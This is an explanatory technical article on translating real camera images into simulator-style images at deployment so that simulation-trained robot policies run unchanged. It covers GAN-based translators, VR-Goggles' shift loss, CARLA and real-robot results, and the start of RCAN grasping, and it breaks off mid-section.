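# Translating real camera images into simulator images at deployment, so that a simulation-trained policy runs unchanged

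## The reality gap and the idea of translating at deployment

A robot controller trained on simulated camera images usually performs badly on real ones. One remedy is real-to-sim translation, which leaves the controller unchanged and uses a learned image converter, the translator, to convert each real camera frame into the simulator's style before the controller receives it. Researchers developed the idea around 2018 and have since used it for navigation, driving, grasping and touch sensing.

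### Policies and simulators

The controller is a policy, a function that maps observations, such as a camera image and the robot's joint angles, to an action, such as a steering angle or a gripper movement. It is usually a neural network, and training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. In imitation learning, training adjusts the weights until the policy reproduces recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, partly at random, and training adjusts the weights to increase its reward.

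All that trial and error is hard to do on a physical robot. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) pointed out that reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or even millions of samples, that a physical robot might spend thousands of hours gathering them, and that random exploration can be dangerous on real hardware. Researchers therefore use a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings move and renders what the camera would record. Current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025). Simulated crashes damage no hardware, and the program stores the exact position of every object, so it can label the training data automatically.

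A simulator only approximates reality, and a policy can score well in it by exploiting the simulator's errors. The reality gap is the set of differences between simulation and reality that make such a policy perform worse on a real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between simulation and reality from the loss of performance it causes, and only the loss matters in practice. If a policy's actions don't depend on the colour of the carpet, a wrongly coloured carpet in the simulator doesn't reduce its performance.

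### How things look and how things move

A simulator computes what the sensors would record in a given state of the world and how that state changes after an action. Errors in the simulated camera images make up the visual gap, and errors in the simulated response to actions make up the dynamics gap.

*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the visual gap. The team used demonstrations from a simulator to train robot arms to open drawers and fridges. The handles had much the same texture as the body of the furniture, so the policy had to pick out fine visual detail. Trained on the simulator's own images, it failed in all twenty real attempts. The team then used a video generator to redraw the same demonstrations as photorealistic footage, leaving the motions and action labels unchanged. After training on this footage, the arm opened the fridge in seven of ten attempts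 and the drawer in nine of ten.

Across all eight tasks in that study, policies trained on raw simulator images had an average success rate of 10%, compared with 71% for those trained on the redrawn images. Some of this difference was due to clutter in the test scenes. On the four tabletop tasks with the main robot arm, the success rate of the policy trained on raw images rose from 20% to 48% once the experimenters removed stray objects that its training scenes had lacked. The figures are rough because each task had only ten attempts, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

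Collisions in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, are an example of the dynamics gap. A simulated robot that hit an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) found that trained policies had learned to exploit this by taking routes that seemed to pass through walls. These policies failed disastrously on a real robot, whose bump sensors force it to stop on contact. The solution was to turn off sliding in the simulator. This is now common practice, although *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found a published codebase that still had sliding on. Changing the camera images would not have fixed the problem, because the real robot would still have stopped when it hit a wall.

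*Physical AI* (2026) recommends two experiments to tell the gaps apart. Replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware exposes a dynamics gap, and comparing sensor readings in matched states exposes an observation gap. A correct plan carried out in the wrong place typically suggests an observation gap, while overshoot and unexpected slipping suggest a dynamics gap. In manipulation, the dynamics gap is harder to close because current physics engines only partly capture friction, contact, motor delay and slack in the gears, as *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) explains.

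Either kind grows in closed loop, where the policy's actions change what it receives next. A slightly wrong turn produces a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes the next turn worse. A test on recorded images doesn't measure this growth, because the next frame is the same whatever the policy does.

### Where to intervene

Engineers can attack the visual gap in the simulated images, in the policy's weights, or in the real images.

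Domain randomisation varies the simulator's appearance so widely during training that real images look like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues gave every training image new random textures for the objects, table, floor and robot, changed the number and position of the lights, shifted the camera, and added up to ten distracting objects to the table. The images did not look realistic, but a network trained only on them located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough to guide grasping in clutter.

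How well randomisation works depends on the task and on what is varied. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that humanoid robots opening doors succeeded only 5–20% of the time on unseen appearances when training included no visual variation. Random solid colours with varied lighting raised success to 65.8–70%, and richer, more realistic materials raised it further. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, random textures and lighting raised average success only from 10% to 20%, with no improvement on the drawer and fridge tasks.

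Sim-to-real translation also changes the simulated images, making them look real before the policy trains on them. In a recent example, a generator took simulated depth video, pictures of the robot and a written description of the scene, and produced realistic footage of drawers and fridges that kept the simulated geometry. At deployment, the policy receives the camera image without translation.

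Engineers can change the policy's weights by retraining it on real data. They can fine-tune a simulation-trained policy on the real robot, or mix real and simulated data from the start, which is called co-training. Unlike methods that work only on images, real data can reduce the dynamics gap as well as the visual one. However, someone has to collect the data along with the robot's actions or rewards, and a markedly different building may require more data.

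The remaining option leaves both the simulator and the policy untouched and translates the real images at deployment:

action = policy(G(camera image))

The camera captures a frame, and the translator G turns it into a picture of the same scene in the simulator's style. The policy computes an action from that picture, the robot moves, and the camera captures the next frame. The policy's weights don't change after simulation training, and in the basic scheme G also stays fixed once trained. This counts as zero-shot transfer, which means the policy runs on the real robot without any training on real data, even though G has usually been trained on real images.

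Aljalbout and colleagues use "real-to-sim" to mean building simulated scenes from real recordings. From here on, "real-to-sim translation" always means running G at deployment.

### How an image translator learns

G has to produce an image that looks like the simulator rendered it and that shows the scene in front of the camera. The second requirement is harder to train for.

The usual tool for the first is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image is genuine, meaning that it came from a target collection rather than from the generator. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to judge more accurately and updating the generator so that its images score as more genuine. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014)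 introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In the ideal case, generated images become indistinguishable from genuine ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. To build a translator, engineers feed the generator camera images and use simulator images as the target collection.

Nothing so far ties a particular output to a particular input. Paired images, which show the same scene in both domains, make this possible by allowing training to penalise the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the correct answer. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, explained that this penalty alone produces blurry images where several outputs are plausible, because blending them gives the smallest average error. Their method, pix2pix, keeps the pixel penalty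 and adds a discriminator that receives the input alongside the output, so that a sharp picture of the wrong scene also counts as a fake.

They tested the parts separately by generating street photographs from maps of labelled regions and measuring the share of pixels that a recognition network labelled correctly. The share was 42% with the pixel penalty alone, 66% with the full method, and 80% for real photographs. Training with no pixel penalty and a discriminator that never received the input gave 22%, because the generator produced nearly the same picture for every input. A robot using such a translator would receive nearly the same realistic image of a corridor whichever way it turned.

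Matched pairs of real and simulated images are laborious to make, because someone has to rebuild the real scene in the simulator with every object and the camera in the right place. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method that doesn't need pairs. It learns from two unmatched sets of images, such as one of real pictures and one of simulated ones.

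A discriminator alone cannot ensure that translation preserves an image's content, since infinitely many mappings produce outputs that collectively look like simulator images. If left and right bends are equally common in the simulator, a generator could turn every left bend into a right one and vice versa without changing the discriminator's score. CycleGAN therefore trains a second translator in the opposite direction and penalises any difference between an image and its round-trip translation, just as a sentence translated from English to French and back should come out unchanged. Only the real-to-simulated translator runs at deployment.

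The round trip rules out many bad mappings, but not all. A translator that swaps left and right bends still completes the round trip perfectly if it is paired with one that swaps them back. Such errors are also a practical concern. *VR-Goggles for Robots* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2018), which presented real-to-sim translation as a general approach to visual control, reported that CycleGAN often confuses one kind of content with another in complex scenes.

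### The first versions

Several groups arrived at the reversed direction at about the same time, with different machinery.

In *Transfer Learning From Synthetic To Real Images Using Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Inoue, Chaudhury and colleagues wanted to find the position of an object on a small board. They used an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a short code and whose decoder rebuilds an image from that code. They trained one autoencoder on 4,131 simulated images. They then copied it, froze the copy's decoder, and retrained its encoder on just 54 real images, each paired with a simulated counterpart, so that the copy turned real images into simulated-looking ones. An earlier version from 2017, under the same title, has the same design.

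The translated images were blurry, but this did little harm because the position detector had trained on the first autoencoder's equally blurry outputs rather than on crisp simulator images. Average error on household objects was 1.5 to 3.5 mm, even over backgrounds absent from training, and distracting objects disappeared from the translated images. Still, this was a perception task in which the network output a position rather than an action, and the network had been fitted to the translator's style from the start.

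For driving, *Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) argues that translating real images into virtual ones is easier than the reverse because it goes from complex to simple. A plain virtual road could correspond to many real roads with different shadows, verges and skies, but a real road has close to one plain virtual counterpart. The translator therefore mostly has to discard detail, such as tree shadows, that a driver does not use to steer.

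DU-drive used a GAN to turn road footage into simulator-style images and a second network to predict the steering angle from them. Its steering error was about 41% lower than that of the same steering network trained directly on real images on one public set of recordings, and about 12% lower on another. When the GAN was trained on its own, these gains shrank to 18% and almost nothing, because its training did not require it to keep the features that matter for steering. The full system solved this by training the GAN and the steering network together on real images labelled with the human driver's steering, so the steering network did not stay fixed. All the tests used recorded images, so the network never controlled a vehicle.

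Xia, Zamir and colleagues (2018) came closest to the later scheme in *Gibson Env*. They built a simulator from scans of 572 real buildings. Its renderings had holes and stitching marks, so they trained one network to repair them and another, called "Goggles", to make real photographs look like the repaired renderings. The scans included real panoramas from known positions, which gave them many paired images, so they did not use a GAN. Both networks moved their images toward a shared appearance. For example, both learned to erase lamps, which scan badly because they are thin and shiny.

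To measure the effect, the team trained networks to estimate depth from a single image. A network trained and tested on real photographs had an error of 0.86 metres. One trained on repaired renderings and tested on photographs passed through the Goggles had an error of 0.91 metres, which rose to 1.56 without the Goggles. A fairer baseline is a network trained on the unrepaired renderings and tested on plain photographs, which had an error of 1.03 metres. The Goggles closed roughly two thirds of the gap between that baseline and training on real data. The team had not yet tested the method on real robots, which they called the ultimate test.

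### Reasons for translating late

Zhang and colleagues gave practical reasons for translating images at deployment, the most direct being that it adds no computation to policy training. Sim-to-real translation has to process every training image, and reinforcement learning uses millions. This advantage matters less for a policy that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. Huang and colleagues needed one or two thousand simulated demonstrations per task, and their fastest generator produced a clip from three camera views in 4.29 seconds on a single GPU.

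Engineers can also use the same policy, unchanged, in many places by collecting about 2,000 images from each new building or street and training another translator. Domain randomisation is meant to let a policy work in new places without any new images, but Zhang and colleagues objected that random variation, however extensive, is not guaranteed to cover the look of any given real place.

The drawback is that the translator has to process every frame before the robot can act on it. Translation was already fast enough in 2018, when DU-drive translated images and predicted steering at 89 frames a second on one graphics card.

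Finally, the translator and the policy can be developed in parallel. Training the translator requires sample images from the simulator and the real place, but no finished policy, so one team can photograph the building while another trains the policy. Earlier methods did not allow this. Inoue and colleagues trained their detector on an autoencoder's outputs, Yang and colleagues trained their steering network jointly with the translator, and Gibson's repair network had to be trained before a policy could be trained on the repaired images.

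## VR-Goggles: navigation and driving with translated images

Zhang and colleagues released VR-Goggles, a system for real-to-sim translation, in 2018 and published it in a robotics journal in 2019. Its translator is a CycleGAN with two extra training losses. A semantic loss discourages the translator from turning one kind of object into another, and a shift loss reduces flicker between frames.

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. In the formulas below, y is a real image and x is a simulated one. G is the translator, and F is the second translator that CycleGAN trains in the opposite direction.

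### Matching the style and keeping the content

The adversarial loss pushes G's outputs towards the look of the simulator:

L_adv(G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_y[log(1 − D(G(y)))]

D is the discriminator, and D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is a genuine simulator image. E_x averages over simulated images, and E_y averages over real ones. Training adjusts D to raise the expression and G to lower it. If D gives genuine images a probability of 0.9 and translated ones 0.1, the expression equals 2 log 0.9, or about −0.2. If G improves until D outputs 0.5 for every image, the expression falls to 2 log 0.5, or about −1.4. F has a loss of the same form, with a discriminator for real images.

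The cycle-consistency loss is CycleGAN's round-trip penalty:

L_cyc = E_y[ ||F(G(y)) − y||₁ ] + E_x[ ||G(F(x)) − x||₁ ]

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences over all pixels. If G removes a chair from an office photograph, F has little information for reconstructing it, so the loss rises.

The semantic loss deals with the swapped content that Zhang and colleagues had noticed in CycleGAN's output for complex scenes. It relies on a segmentation network f, which assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or building. Some simulators can output the correct class of every pixel, so f can learn from simulated images without anyone labelling them by hand. The loss compares the classes before and after translation:

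L_sem = CrossEnt(f(y), f(G(y))) + CrossEnt(f(x), f(F(x)))

Cross-entropy is low when f predicts the same classes for both images and high when it confidently predicts different ones. The weak point is f(y), because the real images are unlabelled and f, which was trained only on simulated images, has to label them. Zhang and colleagues call this "semi" supervision. If f misclassifies a dark hedge as a wall, the loss trains G to produce something that f also classifies as a wall.

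The idea came from CyCADA, an earlier extension of CycleGAN whose developers left the semantic loss out of their large experiments because it needed too much memory. Zhang and colleagues made the loss fit in memory by training on crops instead of whole images. In their *Supplement file of VR-Goggles for Robots*, they explain that with independent random crops, the discriminator can compare real sky with simulated road, which encourages the translator to swap them. They therefore cut both crops from the same position in each training step, which made training much more stable.

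### Flicker and the shift loss

These losses are computed on single images, but a policy receives a stream of them. As a robot moves through an office, most of the picture shifts by only a few pixels between frames. If a chair is clear in one translated frame and blurred into the floor in the next, the policy may alternate between steering towards the chair and away from it.

Image-translation networks are prone to this because they downsample. Ruder, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2017), in *Artistic style transfer for videos and spherical images*, demonstrated the problem in a network that repaints photographs in the style of an artwork. The network reduces the image's width and height by a factor of 4, so it computes its internal features on a grid with points 4 pixels apart. When the photograph moves by exactly 4 pixels, the grid points fall on the same parts of the scene, and the output is the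 same painting moved by 4 pixels. When the photograph moves by 1 pixel, every grid point falls on a slightly different part of the scene, which changes the features and can change the brushwork. In the demonstration, the paintings made from the original photographs and from copies shifted by 4 pixels were nearly identical, while those made from copies shifted by 1, 2 or 3 pixels looked very different.

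Ruder and his co-authors tried removing the downsampling, which made the video steadier but needed far too much memory for most uses. Their main method instead gives the network its own previous output, adjusted for optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved since the last frame. A robot would have to compute that flow for every frame before it could act, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the delay.

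Their shift loss attacks the problem during training:

L_shift(G) = E_y,i,j[ ||shift(G(y)) − G(shift(y))||² ]

The shift moves an image i pixels across and j pixels down. Training draws i and j at random from 1 to s − 1, where s is the downsampling factor, so with a factor of 4 they are 1, 2 or 3. The loss is the squared difference between two versions of the image, one translated and then shifted, the other shifted and then translated. Larger shifts need no separate treatment because the grid pattern repeats every s pixels. The method needs no video or optical flow and adds no computation at deployment.

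A low shift loss shows only that the translation is stable. A translator that turned every photograph into the same flat grey would have a shift loss of zero, and one that replaced every door with a wall could score well too. The shift loss is therefore useful only in combination with the others:

L = L_adv(G) + L_adv(F) + λ_cyc L_cyc + λ_sem L_sem + λ_shift (L_shift(G) + L_shift(F))

The λ factors weight the parts of this sum, none of which depends on the policy. *Learning navigation policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), the doctoral thesis of Zhang, the paper's joint first author, presents this as a strength of the shift loss, since the same loss suits any task. However, training also has no term to protect the details a policy relies on. The driving system DU-drive lost much of its benefit for this reason when its GAN was trained alone.

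Zhang and colleagues first tested the shift loss on artistic video, where they could measure flicker exactly. They used ten clips from *Sintel*, an animated film for which the true motion of every pixel is known, and repainted each in two styles. The average flicker error over the twenty results was 0.127 for a network trained on single frames, 0.102 for one trained with optical flow, and 0.097 for one trained with the shift loss. The shift loss beat optical flow in eighteen of the twenty, tied in one and lost in one. The margin is small, but the optical flow network was trained directly to reduce the error that the test measured, and it needed about three hours of flow computation before training.

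Shifting a whole image only roughly approximates the effect of camera motion, because when a robot drives forward, near objects grow and move outwards in the image while distant ones barely move. Zhang and colleagues assume that the movement in any small region between two frames is close to a shift, which is more plausible at high frame rates and low speeds.

Newer image generators still have the underlying problem. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) found it in Stable Diffusion, which builds an image by removing noise from a compressed version of it. When the researchers moved the compressed version in small steps, textures stuck in place and then jumped. They replaced the network's resampling layers with ones designed to respond smoothly to shifts, but the smoothness declined during training. Their solution included a loss of the same form as the shift loss, the squared difference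 between the shifted output and the output for the shifted input.

### Driving in simulated rain

Driving systems are difficult to compare on a real road because conditions differ from run to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their main driving comparison in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and used an unfamiliar weather condition to stand in for the real world. CARLA's public dataset contains driving recorded in ordinary daytime, daytime after rain, clear sunset and daytime hard rain. They trained the policy by imitation on the first three conditions and tested it in hard rain, with the translator turning each frame into one of the training conditions.

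The car and the physics are the same in every weather, so any loss of performance comes from the images. The experiment therefore isolates the visual gap and does not test the dynamics gap. Translation is also easier in one respect, because the same program renders both kinds of image from the same models of streets and cars.

The policy received a 200 by 88 pixel image, the car's speed and a command from a route planner, such as "left" or "follow the line". It output steering, acceleration and braking. Its training already included random changes in brightness, contrast and tone, as well as blur, noise and masked-out rectangles, so the baseline without translation had some protection against unfamiliar images.

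*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) defined the benchmark's four tasks. In the town that Zhang and colleagues used, the goal in the easiest task is straight ahead, 200 metres away on average. In the next task, the route has one turn and the goal is 400 metres away on average. The navigation task has routes of any shape, averaging 770 metres, and the hardest task adds moving cars and pedestrians. Each task has 25 routes. A run succeeds if the car reaches the goal within the time it would take to drive the best route at 10 km/h, which is a little over four and a half minutes for a 770-metre route. A run can succeed even if the car collides with something or drives on the pavement, because neither ends the run.

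Here are the success rates in hard rain for the policy trained in three weathers:

| Images the policy received | Straight | One turn | Navigation | Navigation with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated rain | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Translated by CycleGAN | 96% | 61.3% | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Translated by CycleGAN with the shift loss | 100% | 76% | 61.3% | 56% |

The first row shows how errors add up in closed loop. The policy completed most straight roads in the rain but none of the longer routes, where a single bad turn can cause failure.

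Each method used three translators, one for each training weather, and the scores for translated images are averages over the three. On the hardest task, the shift loss increased completed runs from 26 to 42 out of 75. These were the same 25 routes driven three times, so they provide less evidence than 75 different routes would. Still, the shift loss increased completed runs on all four tasks, by 11 to 16 on the three harder ones.

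On straight routes, the policy did better in the rain with translation than in the weathers it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues note this oddity and point out a similar one in the original CARLA results. Each of the 25 routes counts for four percentage points, so such small differences mean little. On the longer routes, translation recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost in the rain.

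Zhang and colleagues also trained policies in a single weather condition each, and for some of these the shift loss brought no improvement over plain CycleGAN. The 21-point gain on the hardest task was measured with one policy, so it is not a reliable estimate of what the loss would add elsewhere.

Training the three-weather policy took almost 16 hours on one graphics card, and each translator took about 15 hours. The translated images hardly changed after the first quarter of the translator's training, so a user could stop much earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran the full schedule to make the comparison with CycleGAN fair.

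Later policies have scored higher without any translation. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) describes a camera-based policy that completed every route of the original CARLA benchmark in a town and weathers absent from its training. That benchmark's test weathers are milder than hard rain, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, they show that the policy was partly responsible for the low scores in the table, and an engineer who can retrain the policy may gain more by doing so than by improving the translator.

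### Looking for chairs in an office

The indoor experiment used a real robot. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated office in the robot simulator Gazebo and trained a policy by reinforcement learning to drive to a chair using only a forward-facing colour camera. The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching the chair and penalties of 0.005 for each step and 0.05 for each collision, which encouraged short, collision-free routes.

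They then moved the policy to a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled robot, in a real office. The Gazebo simulator does not provide the class of each pixel, so this translator had no semantic loss. The robot reached the chair in 0% of runs with untranslated camera images, 60% with CycleGAN and 100% with the shift loss. In the failed runs, it either did not react sensibly to the image or ignored a chair in plain view.

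The number of runs behind these percentages is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues refer only to "a set of real-world experiments". A rate of 60% could mean three runs out of five. Even with so few runs, the difference between 0% and 100% is probably real, but the one between 60% and 100% could be luck. The latter difference is in the same direction as in the larger CARLA test.

The robot produced a new command 13 times a second on a Jetson TX2, a small onboard computer. That leaves about 77 milliseconds to translate each image and choose a command, which is fast enough for a slow indoor robot. For a different type of chair, Zhang and colleagues trained another translator and left the policy unchanged.

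Zhang and colleagues also tested how much training the policy would need with domain randomisation instead of image translation. They gave each of eight parallel copies of the simulated office its own set of textures. The policy never learned to find the chair, even after eight times as much training as the ordinary policy needed. This is weak evidence against domain randomisation. Tobin and colleagues had generated new textures for every image, but Gazebo made frequent changes difficult, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that more copies with more textures would have worked better. They attributed the failure to the reward, because the robot rarely finds a chair and is rewarded only when it does. Varied textures make it even harder to learn from so little feedback.

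Another alternative, progressive networks, freezes the trained policy and trains a second network beside it that can reuse its features. The method learned a visually different office much faster than a new policy would have, but it needs another round of reinforcement learning in each new place.

### Night driving

For the outdoor test, Zhang and colleagues took a policy trained in daytime CARLA scenes and ran it at night on a Bulldog, a four-wheeled research vehicle. They had trained the translator on night recordings from RobotCar, a public collection of footage from a car driven repeatedly through Oxford. It turned each frame from the Bulldog's camera into a daytime CARLA scene. The translated images were usable even though the training footage came from a different vehicle.

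The vehicle followed the road only when its camera images were translated. Even then it tended to turn right, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the policy's training in a simulator where cars drive on the right. A translator changes only the policy's input, so it cannot remove a bias learned in training.

The published evidence consists of two illustrated sequences of frames with the steering angle drawn on each. Zhang and colleagues reported no success rates because they considered real-world driving difficult to score. They compared VR-Goggles only with no translation, so the test does not show whether the shift loss helped outdoors. The vehicle kept to a road at night, but they fixed the route planner's command to "straight" throughout, so the vehicle never had to choose a turn or follow a route.

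### Several translations of the same frame

CycleGAN produces one output for each input. In the CARLA test, this meant choosing a translator for only one of the three weathers in which the policy had learned to drive. In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) proposed translating each frame into several weathers and using the policy's uncertainty to choose between the resulting actions. Tai was also a joint first author of VR-Goggles.

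The translator splits an image into a content code, a grid that keeps the layout of the scene, and a style code, eight numbers that capture its general appearance. Combining the content code of a rainy street with a sunset style code gives the same street at sunset. As with CycleGAN, the training images are unpaired. The translator is trained to reconstruct an image from its own codes, and to recover from a translated image the content and style codes used to produce it. A discriminator checks that the translated image looks like an image from the target domain.

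The policy has to be a special one, because it must output an uncertainty alongside each action. For a single action such as steering, its training loss is

L = ½ e^(−u) (a − â)² + ½ u

where a is what the demonstrator did, â is the policy's prediction and u is the logarithm of the predicted variance σ². A large u shrinks the first term, so the policy pays less for a wrong action when it has declared itself uncertain. The second term makes a large u costly, which stops the policy from declaring itself uncertain all the time. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

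e^u = σ² = the average of (a − â)²

so the best value for the variance is the squared error that the policy should expect for images of this kind. Suppose that two identical images appear in the training data, one with steering of −0.3 and the other with +0.3. The best prediction is 0, and the best σ is 0.3. The policy has learned that the demonstrations disagree in this situation.

At each moment of driving, the system goes through these steps:

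1. The encoder for rainy images extracts the content code from the camera frame.
2. The system obtains three style codes, either by encoding a stored image from each of the three training weathers or by drawing random numbers.
3. The decoder combines the content code with each style code, which gives three pictures of the same street.
4. The policy processes each picture, together with the car's speed and the planner's command, and outputs steering, acceleration and braking with an uncertainty for each.
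5. For each of the three controls separately, the car executes the value with the lowest uncertainty.

The last step lets the car take its steering from the sunset picture and its braking from the daytime one. The algorithm doesn't check whether the two commands make sense together. In one test example, the car had to turn with another car ahead. The sunset picture led to almost no steering, which could have caused a collision. A different picture led to a firm turn with lower uncertainty, and the car made the turn. On an empty straight road, the uncertainties were nearly equal, and it hardly mattered which picture the system chose.

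Tai and colleagues tested the method on the hardest CARLA task, navigation with traffic in hard rain, using the same division of weathers as before. They ran each method three times on the 25 routes. The results for the ordinary policy come from the VR-Goggles paper. The last two columns give the average distance driven between collisions.

| Policy | Translation | Success | Km between collisions with cars | Km between collisions with fixed objects |
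|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary | CycleGAN | 34.7% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| With uncertainty | None | 14.7% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| With uncertainty | CycleGAN | 44.0% | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| With uncertainty | One training weather | 50.1% | 1.78 | 2.46 |
| With uncertainty | Three random styles | 54.7% | 0.61 | 3.03 |
| With uncertainty | Three training weathers | 60.0% | 2.04 | 9.56 |

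The best variant raised the success rate from 14.7% without translation to 60.0%. Replacing CycleGAN with the new translator and using a single weather gave about 50%. Choosing among images translated into three training weathers added roughly ten points, or seven or eight runs out of 75.

The average of 9.56 km between collisions with fixed objects was raised by one of the three benchmark rounds, which reached 23.09 km. The other two must have averaged about 2.8 km, close to the result for a single weather. The figure for collisions with cars varied much less between rounds, but even the best variant hit another car about every 2 km. With three random styles, the car hit other cars nearly three times as often as with one translation into a known weather, even though it chose the action with the lowest uncertainty.

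The two policies are harder to compare because Tai and colleagues relaxed the time limit, as their policy drove rather cautiously. They note that this does not affect the collision figures, but a run that would have timed out can now succeed. Some of the difference between 34.7% and 44.0% with CycleGAN may therefore come from the extra time.

Their table also leaves out the strongest earlier result, the 56% that the ordinary policy reached with the shift loss in the VR-Goggles paper, though it includes that paper's 0% and 34.7% for the same policy. The new method beats the 56% by only four percentage points, or three runs out of 75, and it had a longer time limit and a specially trained policy. On this evidence, choosing between several translations is not clearly better than making one translation steady. The two ideas could be combined, and Tai and colleagues list consistency between frames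 as future work, along with a test on a real vehicle.

This kind of uncertainty may also fail to detect a bad translation. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. They found that epistemic uncertainty rises on images unlike the training set and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. Tai and colleagues use the aleatoric kind because estimating the epistemic kind usually means running the network many times per frame, which is too slow for driving. Their σ can therefore flag a junction where the demonstrators disagreed. If the translator produces a garbled street unlike the training data, σ may stay low and the car may execute the policy's action.

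## Robot grasping with a translator trained on no real images

Each VR-Goggles translator needed real images of the place where the robot would work, typically about 2,000. James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, trained a translator for robot grasping without any real images. Their method, Randomized-to-Canonical Adaptation Networks (RCAN), renders each simulated scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a fixed, plain style called canonical. The translator learns to turn the random version into the canonical one. At deployment it receives real camera images, and it can translate them if they are similar enough to the random versions.

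RCAN therefore applies domain randomisation to the translator instead of the policy. The translator is easier to train because the simulator provides the correct value of every output pixel, whereas Zhang and colleagues' randomised policy had only a rare reward to learn from.

### Rendering each scene twice

Making two simulated versions of the same scene takes almost no effort, while pairing real images with simulated ones is laborious. The simulated set-up has a Kuka IIWA robot arm, a divided tray, and a camera that views the tray over the arm's shoulder. At the start of each episode, the program drops five objects into the tray, picked at random from 51,300 realistic models, which span 55 categories, and 1,000 shapes made by randomly merging simple solids.

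A grasping policy then practises in this scene so that the pictures show the arm in useful positions. At every time step, the program freezes the scene and covers the objects, tray, arm and floor with textures from a collection of over 5,000 images. It also changes the position, direction and colour of the lights, then renders a picture. Finally, it restores the canonical style, renders the same moment again, and lets the policy continue.

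The program also slightly varies the position and size of the arm and tray, making the same change in both pictures. If it moved the arm in only one, the translator would learn to draw the arm in the wrong place.

Training used no real images, but it did use some knowledge of the real set-up, because James and colleagues built the simulated robot, tray and camera view to roughly match the real ones. The translator learned to handle unfamiliar textures and lighting, but not, for example, a camera on the other side of the tray.

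### Choosing the canonical scene

A patent on the method, *Domain Adaptation Using Simulation to Simulation Transfer* (Wohlhart, James and colleagues, 2022), defines a canonical simulation as one that models the real environment without added noise or randomisation. This definition doesn't specify what the scene should look like, so someone has to decide that for each task.

For grasping, James and colleagues gave the background, tray and arm uniform colours in the simulator images, with a different colour for each link of the arm to make the links easier to track. The light is fixed, so the translator has to replace the shadows in its input with new ones of the right shape and direction. To do that, it has to infer something about the shapes of the objects.

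In the canonical images, the objects keep their textures from the random version. James and colleagues wanted to preserve each object's identity so that a later system could pick up a particular one on request. The translator must therefore distinguish the pixels it should repaint from those it should copy.

### The training losses

For each random picture x_s, the simulator provides the canonical picture x_c, a mask m_c and a depth image d_c. The mask labels every pixel as object, tray, divider, arm or background, and the depth image gives the distance from the camera. The translator G predicts all three, and its main loss adds up the errors:

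L_eq(G) = E[ λ_x ℓ_x(G_x(x_s), x_c) + λ_m ℓ_m(G_m(x_s), m_c) + λ_d ℓ_d(G_d(x_s), d_c) ]

Here G_x, G_m and G_d are the predicted picture, mask and depth, each ℓ measures an error, and the λ factors are weights. For the mask and depth, ℓ is based on the squared difference. For the picture, ℓ compares differences between pairs of pixels, so a uniform error in brightness adds nothing to the loss. James and colleagues chose this measure for the picture because training converged faster with it and performance was no worse.

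The network predicts the mask and depth so that it learns to extract the identity and distance of each surface, which it can then use to generate the image. The robot does not use these two predictions.

James and colleagues added a discriminator, as in pix2pix, to keep the pictures sharp. The adversarial loss L_GAN has the same form as in VR-Goggles, with canonical pictures as the genuine examples. They trained G to minimise L_GAN + L_eq. RCAN does not need CycleGAN's second translator and round trip, because the pixel loss directly penalises errors such as swapping left and right.

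### What the policy receives

The grasping policy comes from *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018). It is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the gripper ends up holding an object above a certain height, and each earlier step subtracts 0.05. To choose an action, the robot samples 64 candidates, finds the six with the highest estimates, and samples again around those six. An action can move or turn the gripper, open or close it, or end the attempt. The robot takes a new picture before each action, so it can follow an object that rolls away.

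QT-Opt was a strong baseline because Kalashnikov and colleagues had trained it on real robots. Seven arms made 580,000 grasps over four months, and the resulting policy succeeded in 87% of attempts on unfamiliar objects. Training on another 28,000 grasps, which the policy made as it improved, raised this to 96%.

In RCAN, the policy receives the translated picture and the original camera picture together:

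action = policy(G(camera image), camera image, gripper open or closed, gripper height)

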